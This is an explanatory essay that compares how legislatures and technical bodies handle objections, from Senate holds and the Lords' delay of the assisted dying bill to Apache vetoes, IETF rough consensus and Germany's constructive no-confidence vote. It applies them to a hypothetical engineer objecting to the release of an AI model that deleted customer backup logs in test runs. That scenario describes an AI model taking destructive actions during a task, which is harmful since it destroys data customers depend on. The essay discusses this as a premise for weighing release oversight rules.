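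The threshold for most bills still applies in December 2026. Donald Trump urged Republicans for much of the year to abolish it to pass a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote. Thune said in February that the votes were "not even close". Republicans then lost their majority in the November elections, and the new Senate meets in January. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, says Democrats will soon discuss changing the filibuster. In RedState's *DOJ Veteran Calls Schumer's Bluff on Ending the Filibuster* (2026), former federal prosecutor Bill Shipley predicts that they will leave it alone because Trump could veto whatever they passed.

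A simple majority of senators could end the filibuster at any time. It has survived because each party expects to be in the minority again. Safety staff at a company could not count on the same restraint, because executives who dislike an objection rule do not expect to need it themselves.

### Holds and the rule against secrecy

The Senate's sixty-vote requirement matters only when a senator objects. The Senate does most of its routine business by unanimous consent, which means a leader proposes to approve something and nobody objects. A hold is a senator's notice to their party leader that they would object to such a proposal. The leaders can still bring the matter to a vote, but they may have to go through the cloture steps first. A hold is therefore a delaying objection, and its strength depends on how much time the Senate is willing to spend overcoming it.

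For decades senators could place holds in secret, and a nominee might wait months without learning who had objected or why. In January 2011 the Senate voted 92 to 4 to end this secrecy. Party leaders are now supposed to honour a hold only if the senator puts it in writing and publishes it in the official record within two days of session. Disclosure shows others whom to persuade and exposes the objector to pressure from colleagues and voters. However, enforcement is weak because it depends on the leaders, and a senator can still object privately to one of them.

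In early 2023, Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, openly began blocking the promotions of generals and admirals, which the Senate normally approves in large batches. He was protesting a Defense Department policy of paying travel costs for service members who had to go to another state for an abortion, and had no objection to the officers themselves. The Senate confirmed a few of the most senior officers separately, but doing the same for everyone would have taken months. By early December, more than 400 promotions were on hold, and some officers were doing two jobs.

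Publicity brought Tuberville's cause national attention and did not shame him into giving up. Other Republicans eventually lost patience and called on the Senate floor for votes on officers by name, while Tuberville objected to one after another. In November a committee approved a temporary rule that would have let the Senate vote on officers in batches. Tuberville lifted his holds on most of the officers on 5 December and on the rest later that month, although the policy had not changed.

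Disclosure deters objectors who would be embarrassed to give their reasons, but it does little to deter those who are proud of them, even when the reasons have nothing to do with the decision being blocked. A relevance test, like the one the EU applies to reasoned opinions, would have excluded Tuberville's objection from the start. A company could use a similar test to prevent an employee from holding up a model over an unrelated dispute about military contracts.

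### Delay in the House of Lords

The unelected House of Lords could once block any bill permanently. For most bills, the Parliament Act 1911 replaced that veto with a power to delay them for about two years. A second Act in 1949 reduced the delay to about one year. Bills solely about tax and spending can become law after a month without the Lords' consent. The Lords kept an absolute veto over any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, so that a government cannot use its majority in the Commons to put off an election.

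England and Fox (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, explain how the Commons can override the Lords. MPs must pass the same bill in two successive parliamentary sessions, which last about a year each, and send it to the Lords at least a month before each session ends. At least a year must pass between the bill's Commons second reading in the first session and its Commons third reading in the second. If the Lords reject the bill both times, it can become law without their agreement. The Lords are also treated as rejecting a bill if they don't finish work on it before the session ends.

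The Commons has used this procedure only seven times since 1911. Ministers usually prefer to accept some changes rather than lose a year, so members of the Lords achieve more by amending bills than by voting them down. The procedure does little to improve a disputed bill, because the second version must be virtually identical to the first, apart from updates and changes that the Lords have agreed. MPs can send the Lords a list of "suggested amendments" with it, but they have formally done so only twice, and the Lords have never accepted one.

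### The assisted dying bill

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill tested these limits in 2025 and 2026. It would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live get help to die if two doctors and an expert panel approved. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, and the Commons passed it in June 2025 by 314 votes to 291.

In the Lords, no Speaker chooses which amendments to debate, and there is no guillotine to impose a time limit on debate. Peers proposed more than 1,200 amendments to the assisted dying bill for England and Wales, which Associated Press' *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales* (2026) describes as probably a record for a bill from outside the government. The Lords added sitting days and spent 14 days on the detailed committee stage without finishing it. Because a private member's bill cannot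 carry over into a new session, the bill fell after a last debate on 24 April 2026, without the Lords ever voting on whether to pass it.

Supporters of the bill called this obstruction. Almost 200 peers signed a letter blaming "deliberate delaying tactics" by a minority, and seven peers had tabled or sponsored more than 800 of the amendments, according to Nation.Cymru's *Assisted dying Bill to fall but issue not going away, say campaigners* (2026). Lord Falconer, who was steering the bill through the Lords, made the same charge in the final debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026). He said that MPs had already spent more than 100 hours on the bill, and that the Lords, whose job was to revise bills, had failed to reach conclusions on it.

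Opponents said they were doing that job. Baroness O'Loan said in the same debate that the government had not consulted on the bill before its introduction, and that medical bodies including the Royal College of Psychiatrists had raised concerns that the bill's sponsor had mostly not addressed. She said at least 244 peers had taken part in the committee stage and 92 had tabled or supported amendments. Lord Farmer argued that nobody could call it a filibuster when the average speech lasted under five minutes.

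Short speeches don't rule out a filibuster, since hundreds of them can take up as much time as a few long ones. A member's total speaking time is also weak evidence. Humanists UK's *Lords’ assisted dying debate transcript is longer than War and Peace*, written to expose a filibuster, found that the longest speaker was Falconer, who had to answer every group of amendments. The pace of debate is better evidence. By O'Loan's count, the Lords had debated more than 800 amendments in 14 days. At that rate, they needed roughly another seven days to finish the committee stage, with two more stages to follow.

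Some of the scrutiny was useful. One peer persuaded Falconer to propose that doctors should have to ask patients why they wanted an assisted death. But that safeguard was lost when the bill ran out of time, as were any other improvements the Lords might have made. Peers who wanted a safer bill and peers who wanted no bill could support the same amendments, but only those who wanted no bill got the result they wanted.

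The deadline favoured the objectors because a bill dies if Parliament does nothing. In the engineer's case, the model goes out at nine unless somebody stops it, so an objector gains nothing by talking past the deadline unless a rule holds the release until the discussion ends. If the company had such a rule but no time limit on the discussion, objectors could block a release by prolonging the discussion, as objectors in the Lords could with a bill.

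Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, brought back an almost identical bill in the next session, which made it possible to override the Lords. This time the elected house rejected it, by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reported. Since June 2025, the number of opponents had fallen by five and the number of supporters by 44. Some MPs may have changed their minds after hearing the Lords' objections, and others may have disliked having to pass the old text almost unchanged. The totals don't show which of these reasons mattered.

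## How do technical organisations decide whether an objection counts?

Legislatures mostly control objections with majorities and deadlines. Groups that write software and technical standards often work by consensus instead, so they need a way to decide whether one person's objection should hold up everyone else. Some check only that the objector has given the right sort of reason, while others have a chair or committee judge whether the reason is good enough.

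### Apache's veto on code

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects, lets individual programmers veto changes to code. Each project has a management committee whose members cast binding votes, +1 for yes and −1 for no. A −1 on a code change "cannot be overruled nor overridden by anyone", and the change stays out until the member who cast it withdraws the vote.

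A member who vetoes a change has to give a technical justification, for example that the change would open a security hole or slow the program down. A veto without one "is invalid and has no weight". The guidelines of one Apache Software Foundation project allow a challenge to a veto's validity, but another voter can then confirm that the veto is valid without agreeing with it. A programmer with a plausible but mistaken reason can therefore block a change indefinitely, and colleagues can only try to persuade them to withdraw the veto.

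The objector does not have to offer an alternative. Some Apache communities treat a −1 vote as a promise to help with a different solution, but the vote remains valid if no help follows. People who have misgivings but no technical reason can sometimes cast a fractional vote instead. A vote of −0.5 means that the voter dislikes the idea but "can't find any rational justification" for the feeling, while −0.9 means that the voter strongly dislikes it but will not block it.

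Apache programmers have less power to stop a release, the packaged version of a program that a project publishes, than to block faulty code when it first comes up for review. Under Apache's rules, "Releases may not be vetoed." A release needs at least three binding votes in favour and more votes for than against. If somebody finds a serious problem, the community will generally cancel the vote, but in most cases the final decision belongs to the volunteer managing the release.

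The Foundation's voting rules give no reason for the difference, but several are likely. Blocking a code change does little harm, because the project can keep using the old code while the author tries again. A release contains months of changes that members have already had the chance to veto. A veto on the release would let one person reopen all of them and delay security fixes. If the release has a bug, the project can publish a corrected version.

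These reasons are much weaker for an AI model. Reviewers cannot read a model's weights line by line as they read a code change, so a dangerous behaviour may first appear when someone tests the finished model. The engineer in the earlier example had no code change to veto. If the company has published the weights, releasing a corrected version does not fix the copies people already have.

### How W3C hears a Formal Objection

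Objectors at W3C have to persuade other people that they are right. In at least one working group, W3C asks them to include the sentence "This is a Formal Objection." Staff then have up to 90 days to investigate and mediate. The staff member in charge should offer the objector a private conversation. If mediation fails, the staff member writes a report that presents both sides fairly. Both sides can see the report before it goes to a council made up mainly of members of W3C's Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group.

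W3C makes objectors do their own research because it fears that the council would otherwise receive more and more disputes and end up making most of the organisation's decisions. The council can still investigate a claim that it thinks may have merit. Its report must give a rationale, which W3C says should address each argument in the objection. Even when the council overrules an objection, the group that won is not allowed to ignore the objection's valid points.

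People with an interest in the dispute can sit on the council. W3C (2023) considered excluding them automatically but could not find a satisfactory definition of an interest. It also worried that automatic exclusion would encourage people to give their views privately to keep their places on the council. An AI company would have the same difficulty, since most of its senior staff own shares whose value may depend on the release. Excluding all of them could leave nobody who understood the model well enough to judge the objection.

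Councils sometimes side with objectors. A list kept by W3C includes an upheld objection to declaring obsolete the standard that lets web pages make a phone vibrate, but a council overruled the remaining objections to a statement of privacy principles. In August 2025, W3C added a stage for refining the charters of new groups, partly to prevent formal objections over small problems that could have been fixed earlier (W3C, 2025).

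### The objections to Decentralized Identifiers

W3C's best-known recent dispute predates the council. In 2021 a working group proposed a standard for decentralized identifiers, which let a person or organisation control an online identifier without relying on a central registry. The standard defined a common format but left creating, looking up and cancelling identifiers to separate "methods", each designed for a particular system such as a blockchain. Developers had already registered dozens of methods.

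Google, Apple and Mozilla filed Formal Objections. Their main complaint was that the working group had not shown that products from different developers would work together. This compatibility depended on the methods, none of which W3C had standardised. Mozilla also objected that some methods used blockchains that consumed enormous amounts of energy. The working group had a reasonable answer to the first complaint, because its charter had excluded methods from its work.

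At that time objections went to W3C's Director, a role W3C called "the highest power" and which was held by Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor. On 30 June 2022 Ralph Swick, acting for Berners-Lee, overruled all the objections. But he also said that in its next phase the working group should propose standard methods and demonstrate that they worked together. Reviewers could then consider energy use and how decentralised each method really was. W3C published the standard in July.

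The objectors held up the standard for about ten months and said clearly what evidence was missing. W3C agreed the evidence was worth having but did not require it for approval. That was defensible for a file format, because cautious companies could wait for better methods before using it. The same ruling on an AI model would mean releasing it now and running the missing tests later, when customers might already have lost their backup logs.

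### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet, has no formal members, so it has no list of eligible voters. Anyone can join a working group's discussion, and the group's chair decides when it has reached "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains what this should mean, though its guidance is not binding. The group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. It can go ahead despite a real shortcoming if it has understood the problem and has good reason to think that fixing it is not worth the trade-offs. The objector should get an explanation.

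Resnick gives two examples to show why counting people is a poor test. In one, a few engineers warn that a protocol will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. A hundred others reply that the document is ready, but nobody answers the warning, so there is not even rough consensus. In the other, a handful of experts reject one colleague's favourite algorithm after discussing it properly, and the colleague recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to demand it. The chair asks whether they have new information and, if they have none, can declare rough consensus for the experts' choice.

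By this standard, a hundred messages saying that the model is ready to ship would not answer the objection of the engineer who saw it delete three sets of logs, but one colleague would answer it by showing that the test had a faulty file system.

Resnick also wants chairs to separate preferences from objections. Asking "Is everyone OK with choice A?" invites people to say what they would have liked better, so he suggests asking whether anyone cannot live with choice A. An unanswered technical problem remains open even if the person who raised it gives up or leaves. Two objectors also cannot resolve their objections by agreeing to drop their complaints about each other's proposals, because that leaves both problems unsolved. At Apache, by contrast, a veto ends when its author withdraws it, whether or not anyone has fixed the code.

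### The blocking "DISCUSS"

A working group sends its finished document to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose members, called area directors, each help oversee one field of the IETF's work. Under the IESG's ballot procedures (2025), any area director can block the document by voting "Discuss", but must post an explanation with the vote.

The criteria for blocking a document date from 2014, and the IESG still lists them as active. Nottingham (2023) reproduced them in *DISCUSS Criteria*, a proposal to give the wider IETF community control over them. Good grounds include a serious security hole, a specification nobody could implement, or likely damage to the internet if many people used the protocol. An area director should not block a document over style or a preference for a different but equally sound approach. They also should not repeat points that the working group has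 properly dealt with, or paste in an outsider's review that they cannot personally defend.

The criteria also rule out an "IOU", their term for saying that something is wrong and promising to explain later. An area director who needs more time should vote "Defer", which normally postpones the decision until the next meeting. The engineer's objection is not an IOU, because the engineer can describe the failure exactly, even though its cause is unknown.

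Two of the other exclusions would work badly for AI. Under the first, an area director should not raise new issues about unchanged text that they have already reviewed, because "Review is potentially an endless process". This makes sense for a document, which a careful reader can finish reviewing. But testers can only sample a model's behaviour, so even a careful tester may not discover a serious failure until the fortieth trial. Under the second exclusion, an area director should not block an extension to a protocol because of a fault in the original. A company with a similar rule could dismiss an objection to a new model by pointing out that the old one had the same fault.

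The IETF expects an objection to identify a problem that the authors can fix, but the objector does not have to supply the fix. Its advice to area directors, last updated in 2012, says that reasons must be "clear and actionable" and that it is "much better" to suggest a solution. When a document has flaws that nobody can fix, an area director would normally abstain, which records disapproval without blocking the document. But the IETF's criteria let the director block it if publication might do significant damage to the internet.

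One area director can delay a document but cannot block it indefinitely alone. If the document returns to a second meeting with a single "Discuss" against it, no other director supports that position and there are enough favourable votes, the IESG approves it. If a colleague supports the "Discuss" in writing, this shortcut is unavailable, so two directors can prolong the delay. The chair can break a deadlock by requiring every area director to read the document and vote. Approval then takes two-thirds of those without a conflict of interest, with no more than two against, so three directors can send the document back.

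### An appeal about encryption

The IETF relies heavily on chairs' judgement, and objectors can appeal if they think a chair got it wrong. An appeal goes first to the group's area director, then to the IESG, and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The IESG (2025) requires appellants to identify the decision, give their grounds and say what remedy they want, all within two months of the decision becoming public. The remedy could simply be to cancel the decision. The IAB (2026) has similar rules and refuses to process "egregiously verbose" appeals.

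A dispute that began in 2025 over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, tested these rules. ML-KEM is a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Many systems combine it with an older method, so that an eavesdropper must break both. A draft before the TLS working group described how to use ML-KEM alone. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, explains that the objectors thought it reckless to drop the older method, because anyone recording traffic today could read it later if ML-KEM failed. They did not say ML-KEM was broken. The responsible area director thought that preferring the combination did not amount to finding a flaw in the draft.

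On 15 April 2025 the chairs declared consensus to adopt the draft as a working-group project, and the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained the same day. According to the IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the area director refused to process his complaint in June, partly because it included a statement denying the IETF its usual rights to reuse contributions. On 1 October the IESG agreed that this was a proper reason to stop and ask for clarification. It did not rule on whether the working group had reached consensus, and gave Bernstein 14 days to file again.

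Bernstein could have removed the statement at any time, and the IETF can't reasonably let each participant set their own terms. But over more than five months, an objection about encryption had turned into an argument about copyright. Later appeals also failed, including one that the IAB denied in June 2026. In a clarification quoted in the mailing-list post *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the IAB said it had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion. An appeal body that checks only whether chairs stayed within their discretion can let a bad decision stand.

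The objectors had more influence inside the working group. In December 2025 the chairs found no consensus to publish the draft. One critic dropped his technical objections after the authors revised it. In July 2026 the chairs declared rough consensus, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked for the figures and the method behind them, and one of the chairs replied that they would not release further analysis.

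Ivezic thinks the working group reached a defensible answer but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction without explaining how they had arrived at it or why they considered each main objection answered. The criticism is fair, because the chairs had themselves said that raw numbers do not establish consensus. A list of the objections with a reply to each would have been closer to what Resnick describes. The revised draft did include new security text and a note that the IETF was making no statement about the method's suitability. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) then invited final comments until 13 August.

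### Negative votes at ISO and IEC

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which set worldwide standards for industry, count the votes of national standards bodies on each draft international standard. But under the ISO/IEC Directives, the organisations' joint rules, a national body that votes no must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count.

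Excluding negative votes that give no technical reasons can change the result. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the voting members of the committee responsible for it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Suppose 24 committee members vote, 15 for and 9 against, and nobody else takes part. The draft fails with 62.5 per cent support. If five of the nine opponents gave no technical reasons, their votes are excluded and the draft passes by 15 to 4, with 79 per cent support and 21 per cent opposition.

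A national body that votes no can say which changes would lead it to vote yes. It cannot vote yes on condition that the committee makes those changes, so a body that thinks a draft needs repair has to oppose it openly. Yes votes need no justification. A company that copied this rule would ask its engineer to explain three failures in forty but let everyone else approve the release without giving reasons.

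For committee discussions, ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Committee leaders must try to address such opposition but do not have to resolve it. This approach is close to the IETF's rough consensus but gives more weight to who is objecting.

### Testing objections in Holacracy and sociocracy

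Sociocracy is a way of running organisations that the Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg developed at his family's electrical company. A group adopts a proposal when nobody has a "paramount" objection, meaning a reasoned objection about the group's ability to achieve its aims. Holacracy, which the American software entrepreneur Brian Robertson created in the 2000s, has a similar procedure with a more formal test. Its constitution applies the test to changes in a team's roles and policies, so a person whose role included launching products could normally launch one without asking the team.

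In a Holacracy meeting, a facilitator can ask the objector a series of questions. Would the proposal cause harm, or is it merely unnecessary or incomplete? Would adopting it create the problem, or does the problem already exist? Would it interfere with one of the objector's own roles? Is the harm certain, and if not, would the team have time to adapt before it became serious? Practitioners often shorten the last question to whether the proposal is "safe enough to try".

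The engineer's objection would probably count. Losing a customer's backup logs is harmful, the release would expose customers to that harm for the first time, and testing the model is the engineer's job. A customer might also notice the loss too late for the company to do anything about it. But an objection from a colleague in sales who had seen the same three failures might not count, because preventing them was not part of that colleague's role.

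The usual criticism of testing objections is that each question gives the facilitator another chance to dismiss the objection, and someone with a well-founded worry may not be able to defend it on the spot in front of impatient colleagues. Holacracy's constitution guards against this by letting the facilitator judge only whether the objector has given a logical argument for each point, not whether the argument is accurate or important. This standard is generous in principle, but it favours people who argue well under pressure. Some sociocracy trainers avoid formal tests for this reason and have the group explore the concern together.

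Once an objection passes the test, Holacracy also requires the objector to look for an amendment that would remove the problem and still meet the proposer's need. Other people can help, and the attempt does not have to succeed. If the facilitator decides that the objector is not trying in good faith, the objection lapses. Under this rule, an engineer who did not know how to fix a model could maintain an objection to its release by working on the problem, but not by just repeating that the release was unsafe.

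The table compares the main rules.

| Objection | Grounds required | Effect | Who judges it | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, code change | Technical justification | Blocks the change until withdrawn | Other voters, on validity only | None |
| Apache, release | None | Counts as one vote against | Nobody | Majority, with at least three in favour |
| W3C, Formal Objection | Substantive arguments | Requires mediation, then a ruling | Council | Council can overrule |
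| IETF, working group | Unresolved technical problem | Requires an answer | Chair, subject to appeal | Chair can declare rough consensus once the group has addressed it |
| IETF, "Discuss" | Specific, serious fault | Blocks publication | Other area directors | At a second meeting if no other director supports it, or by a two-thirds vote with at most two against |
| ISO/IEC, vote on a draft | Technical reasons | Counts towards the one-quarter limit | Officials counting the votes | Two-thirds majority, with no more than a quarter against |
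| Holacracy, role or policy change | Harm from the proposal that affects the objector's role | Blocks the proposal until amended | Facilitator, on logic only | None, but it lapses if the objector stops seeking a solution |

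## Should an objector have to offer an alternative?

Holacracy requires an objector to look for a solution but accepts that the search may fail. Germany's constitution is stricter, since members of parliament cannot dismiss a chancellor until a majority of them has elected a successor. A company could adopt the same principle and halt a release only if the objector had a better plan.

### The case for and the case against

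People can oppose the same plan for incompatible reasons, as Rachael Maskell and the Conservatives did with the 2025 welfare bill. Such opponents may be able to block a plan together, but any change that pleased one side would annoy the other. If they had to agree on an alternative first, they could no longer act together.

The requirement also makes obstruction harder, because someone who only wants to cause delay would have to write a workable plan and defend it against the same kind of criticism they make of other people's plans. It can save time too, because colleagues can accept or reject the plan at once instead of guessing what would satisfy the objector.

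But the engineer found the deleted logs in an afternoon, and fixing the fault might take another team weeks of retraining. The engineer does not know how to do that work, could not finish it by nine, and has no authority to order it. Under a strict requirement, the objection would fail even if it was entirely true. The requirement would also be hardest to meet for the most worrying faults, the ones nobody yet knows how to fix.

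Waiting is an alternative, and engineers proposed it in 1986 when they wanted to delay the launch of the space shuttle Challenger until the weather was warmer. Defenders of the requirement can answer that waiting costs money and that anyone can suggest it without much thought. That is a good reason to limit how long a hold lasts, but not to make the engineer design a repair.

A strict requirement can also let a minority win. On a release committee of ten, four members might want a general release tomorrow, three another month of testing, and three a trial with twenty customers. Six members oppose the general release, but if they have to agree on one alternative and cannot, the release goes ahead with the support of four.

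### Germany's constructive vote of no confidence

Under the constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, a chancellor had to resign if parliament passed a motion of no confidence, even if the parties behind it had not agreed on a successor. Frau (2023), in *La funzione (fraintesa) della sfiducia costruttiva*, traces the remedy to two German lawyers. In 1928 Carl Schmitt argued that a no-confidence vote should have no legal effect if its supporters had contradictory motives, as German nationalists and communists would. In 1932 Ernst Fraenkel proposed requiring the motion to name a new chancellor.

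That same year Communists and Nazis did vote together against the government of Franz von Papen, which lost by 512 votes to 42. The vote had no legal effect, because the president had already signed a decree dissolving parliament, but it showed how little support Papen had.

Few Weimar governments fell because of motions of this kind. The republic had about twenty cabinets in fourteen years, but Frau reports that parliament passed only three no-confidence motions, including the one against Papen. Most of the other cabinets ended because a coalition broke up, an election intervened or the chancellor lost the president's backing. A duty to name a successor would not have held those coalitions together.

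West Germany adopted the idea anyway in its 1949 constitution. Under Article 67 the Bundestag, the German parliament, can express no confidence in a chancellor only by electing a successor with the votes of a majority of all its members. The federal president must then dismiss the old chancellor and appoint the new one. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote.

F-NEWS's *57 Prozent erwarten Koalitionsbruch* applies this to the present chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A challenger needs the votes of 316 of the Bundestag's 630 members in a secret ballot, so an absence or abstention helps Merz as much as a vote against the challenger. A quarter of the members, or 158, must sign the motion and name their candidate. The far-right AfD has 150 seats, so it cannot propose a motion alone.

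The first attempt came in April 1972. Several members of the governing coalition had gone over to the Christian Democratic opposition, mostly because they disliked Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of reconciliation with the Communist east. The opposition leader, Rainer Barzel, appeared to have a majority of one, but he received only 247 of the 249 votes he needed. It later emerged that two opposition members had taken bribes from the East German secret police, as Deutschlandmuseum's *Chancellor Brandt remains in office* recounts.

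Brandt kept his job, but the next day the Bundestag split 247 to 247 on his budget, so it failed. His opponents did not have enough votes to replace him, and he did not have enough to pass his own measures. He ended the deadlock by deliberately losing a confidence vote in September, which allowed the president to call an early election that Brandt won.

The procedure succeeded ten years later. The Free Democrats, a small liberal party, fell out with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's Social Democrats, and their ministers resigned. Schmidt wanted new elections. The Free Democrats feared losing all their seats and allied with the Christian Democrats instead, according to EBSCO. On 1 October 1982 the Bundestag elected Helmut Kohl by 256 votes to 235. Hildegard Hamm-Brücher, a Free Democrat who opposed the change, told the chamber that Kohl should not replace Schmidt without a decision by the voters.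 Kohl evidently took this objection seriously, because he too arranged to lose a confidence vote and won an election the following March.

Frau thinks the main purpose of the constructive vote is to put parliament above the executive whenever parliament can form a majority for something, and that most people misunderstand it when they describe it as a way to keep governments in office. His reading fits the events of 1982, when Schmidt could not stop a majority that had chosen his replacement. In 1972 neither side had such a majority, and the rule favoured the incumbent.

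### Spain, and what the rule does for stability

Spain's 1978 constitution contains a similar rule. A tenth of the deputies in the lower house can propose a motion of censure, which must name a candidate for prime minister and needs 176 of the 350 votes. The first such motion to succeed came in 2018, after a court convicted several people linked to the governing People's Party in a large corruption case. On 1 June deputies removed the prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, by 180 votes to 169 and installed Pedro Sánchez, whose Socialists held only 84 seats.

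Sánchez's supporters included the left-wing party Podemos, Catalan separatists and conservative Basque nationalists. They agreed on replacing Rajoy with him, but on little else. Eight months later the Catalan parties helped to vote down his budget, and he called an election. Schmitt would probably have seen this as the kind of coalition he wanted to disarm. A duty to name a successor is a weak test of whether objectors have a common plan, because people can agree on a person without agreeing on what that person should do.

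In 2026 the rule protected Sánchez. On 25 June, 178 deputies, two more than an absolute majority, backed a non-binding PP motion calling on him to resign and to consider a confidence vote (RTVE, *El Congreso solicita a Sánchez que valore una cuestión de confianza*, 2026). The Catalan separatist party Junts supplied the decisive votes but stressed that its reasons differed from the PP's (Nació Digital, *El Congrés reclama a Sánchez una qüestió de confiança*). A Socialist deputy taunted the PP for not daring to propose a motion of censure. The PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, had already said that a censure motion would only strengthen Sánchez (Martínez, *Feijóo se resiste a la moción de censura*, 2026).

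Sánchez stayed in office until he lost the general election in late November. His government had not presented a budget during the parliamentary term, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Feijoo apuesta por un Gobierno de coalición con Vox* (2026). The constructive vote had stopped a majority that agreed only on opposing him from leaving Spain without a prime minister, but it could not give him a majority for anything else.

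Comparative research finds that the rule helps governments to last, though less reliably than its supporters hope. *Party-system polarisation, legislative institutions and cabinet survival in 28 parliamentary democracies, 1945–2019* (Bergmann, Bäck and Saalfeld, 2022) analysed 752 cabinets. Strong extreme parties made cabinets more likely to fall between elections, but the constructive vote softened this effect. *L'elisir di lunga vita?* (Improta, 2022) also found that governments survived longer under the rule, but only for discretionary dissolutions, which politicians choose to bring about.

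Belgium's governments became clearly more stable after it adopted a constructive vote in the 1990s. The results in Israel are mixed. Israel adopted the full rule in 2014 and then held five elections between April 2019 and November 2022. Its parliament can vote to dissolve itself without naming a new prime minister, so members who agree only on ending a government can still do so. If a company rejected every objection that came without an alternative, its staff might likewise take their complaints to a regulator or a journalist.

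There is also some evidence that requiring an alternative discourages obstruction. In *Government–Opposition Relations and the Vote of No-Confidence*, Tuttnauer and Hazan (2024) studied how 59 opposition parties in 16 countries voted on legislation. The parties were less confrontational where the rules made it harder to propose or win a no-confidence vote. This is a correlation, and countries with a more cooperative political culture may have been more likely to choose such rules. A less confrontational opposition is also not always a good sign, because a government can be stable without being effective, as Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson note in a paper proposal, *Government Termination and Government Stability*.

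### The American motion to recommit

The US House of Representatives has moved in the opposite direction. Just before the final vote on most major bills, an opponent can move to send the bill back to a committee. In practice, this motion to recommit is reserved for the minority party, and the committee that sets the terms of debate cannot block it.

Until 2021, a motion to recommit in the US House could instruct the committee to return the bill immediately with a particular amendment, so the minority could offer an alternative and get a vote on it within minutes. Since 2021, the motion can only send the bill back to committee without an amendment, and members cannot debate it.

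The majority made this change because the minority had used alternatives to obstruct legislation. Indivisible, a progressive advocacy group that supported the new rule, cites a resolution to end American support for the war in Yemen. Republicans moved to add a passage about confronting antisemitism. Democrats agreed with it and voted for it unanimously, but the addition cost the resolution its special procedural status and forced supporters to seek another vote. The proposal looked constructive but obstructed the resolution, which suggests that a company could not rely on a required alternative to prove an objector's good faith.

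Closing this loophole also reduced ordinary House members' power to amend bills. According to an analysis from Claremont McKenna College, the change would end the abuse, but it fits a longer trend of members handing that power to their party leaders. Members of the minority still write the amendments they would have offered and put them in the official record, but nobody has to vote on them.

The motion almost always fails. The Congressional Research Service counts one success since the change. On 1 May 2024, six Republicans joined 204 Democrats to send back a mining bill by 210 votes to 204. Sending a bill back can kill it, but the House took this one up again a week later and passed it by 216 votes to 195.

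### Pointing out harm at work

Researchers who study organisations distinguish two ways of speaking up. Promotive voice means proposing improvements, such as a faster way to assemble a part. Prohibitive voice means pointing out harm, such as a colleague's dangerous shortcut. A rule that every objection must include an alternative lets people point out harm only if they can also propose an improvement.

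Li, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *The Content of the Message Matters*, tested whether promotive and prohibitive voice have different effects on gains in team productivity and safety, using data on 88 production teams with 1,059 employees. Teams with more promotive voice made larger productivity gains, apparently by innovating more. Teams with more prohibitive voice made larger safety gains, apparently because members monitored one another more closely.

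The study did not randomly assign teams to one kind of speaking up or the other, so something else, such as a good supervisor, may explain part of the pattern. Warning a coworker about a shortcut also differs from using a formal power to stop the line. Even so, the results count against treating a warning as incomplete unless it comes with a proposed fix. Warnings were associated with better safety in these teams, and a rule that discouraged them might have made the teams less safe. A summary from Maryland Smith (2018), the business school where some of the researchers worked, advises managers to encourage both kinds of voice and to invite people to report problems without fear.

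That fear matters more for warnings than for suggestions. Liang, Farh and Farh surveyed 239 employees in China and their supervisors, and compared three motives for speaking up (described in HKUST, 2013). Psychological safety, roughly the belief that speaking up will not bring punishment, best predicted warnings ("prohibitive voice"). A sense of duty to bring about improvements strongly predicted suggestions ("promotive voice").

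Employees have some reason to be afraid of raising problems. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Melissa Chamberlin, Daniel Newton and Jeffery LePine found that people who used promotive voice tended to get better ratings for job performance, while those who used prohibitive voice tended to get worse ones. These are correlations too, and some people may complain more because their work is going badly. But managers may also think less of somebody who brings them a problem without a solution, and Baker (2018) argued that prohibitive voice is more likely than promotive voice to cause personal conflict. Requiring an alternative would add a formal penalty to the informal ones that objectors may already face.

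### When the requirement makes sense

If parliament dismisses a chancellor and cannot agree on another, somebody still has to run the ministries, usually a caretaker without a majority. The members who want a change also have the power to choose a successor, so the German rule requires only what they can provide.

Holding an AI release is different in both respects. Customers can keep using the old model during a hold, and the company can resume the release afterwards. The engineer who objects has no power to choose what the company does instead. It makes more sense for the company to ask objectors for any suggestions they have, as W3C does, and to leave the repair to people with the staff and authority to carry it out.

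The argument for requiring an alternative is stronger when waiting is dangerous. Suppose the new model fixes a security hole in the one customers already use. Every day of delay leaves them exposed, so an objector should have to either explain why keeping the old model is safer or suggest a stopgap, such as switching off the vulnerable feature.

The argument also grows stronger as a hold gets longer. A company can treat a three-day hold as a postponement, but after three months it has in effect chosen a different plan. Someone should have to say what that plan is, though it need not be the engineer. A company could let the engineer start a short hold by describing the fault, and require the head of the product to propose a repair, a narrower release or a cancellation before anyone extended it.

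## Do workers use the authority to stop unsafe work?

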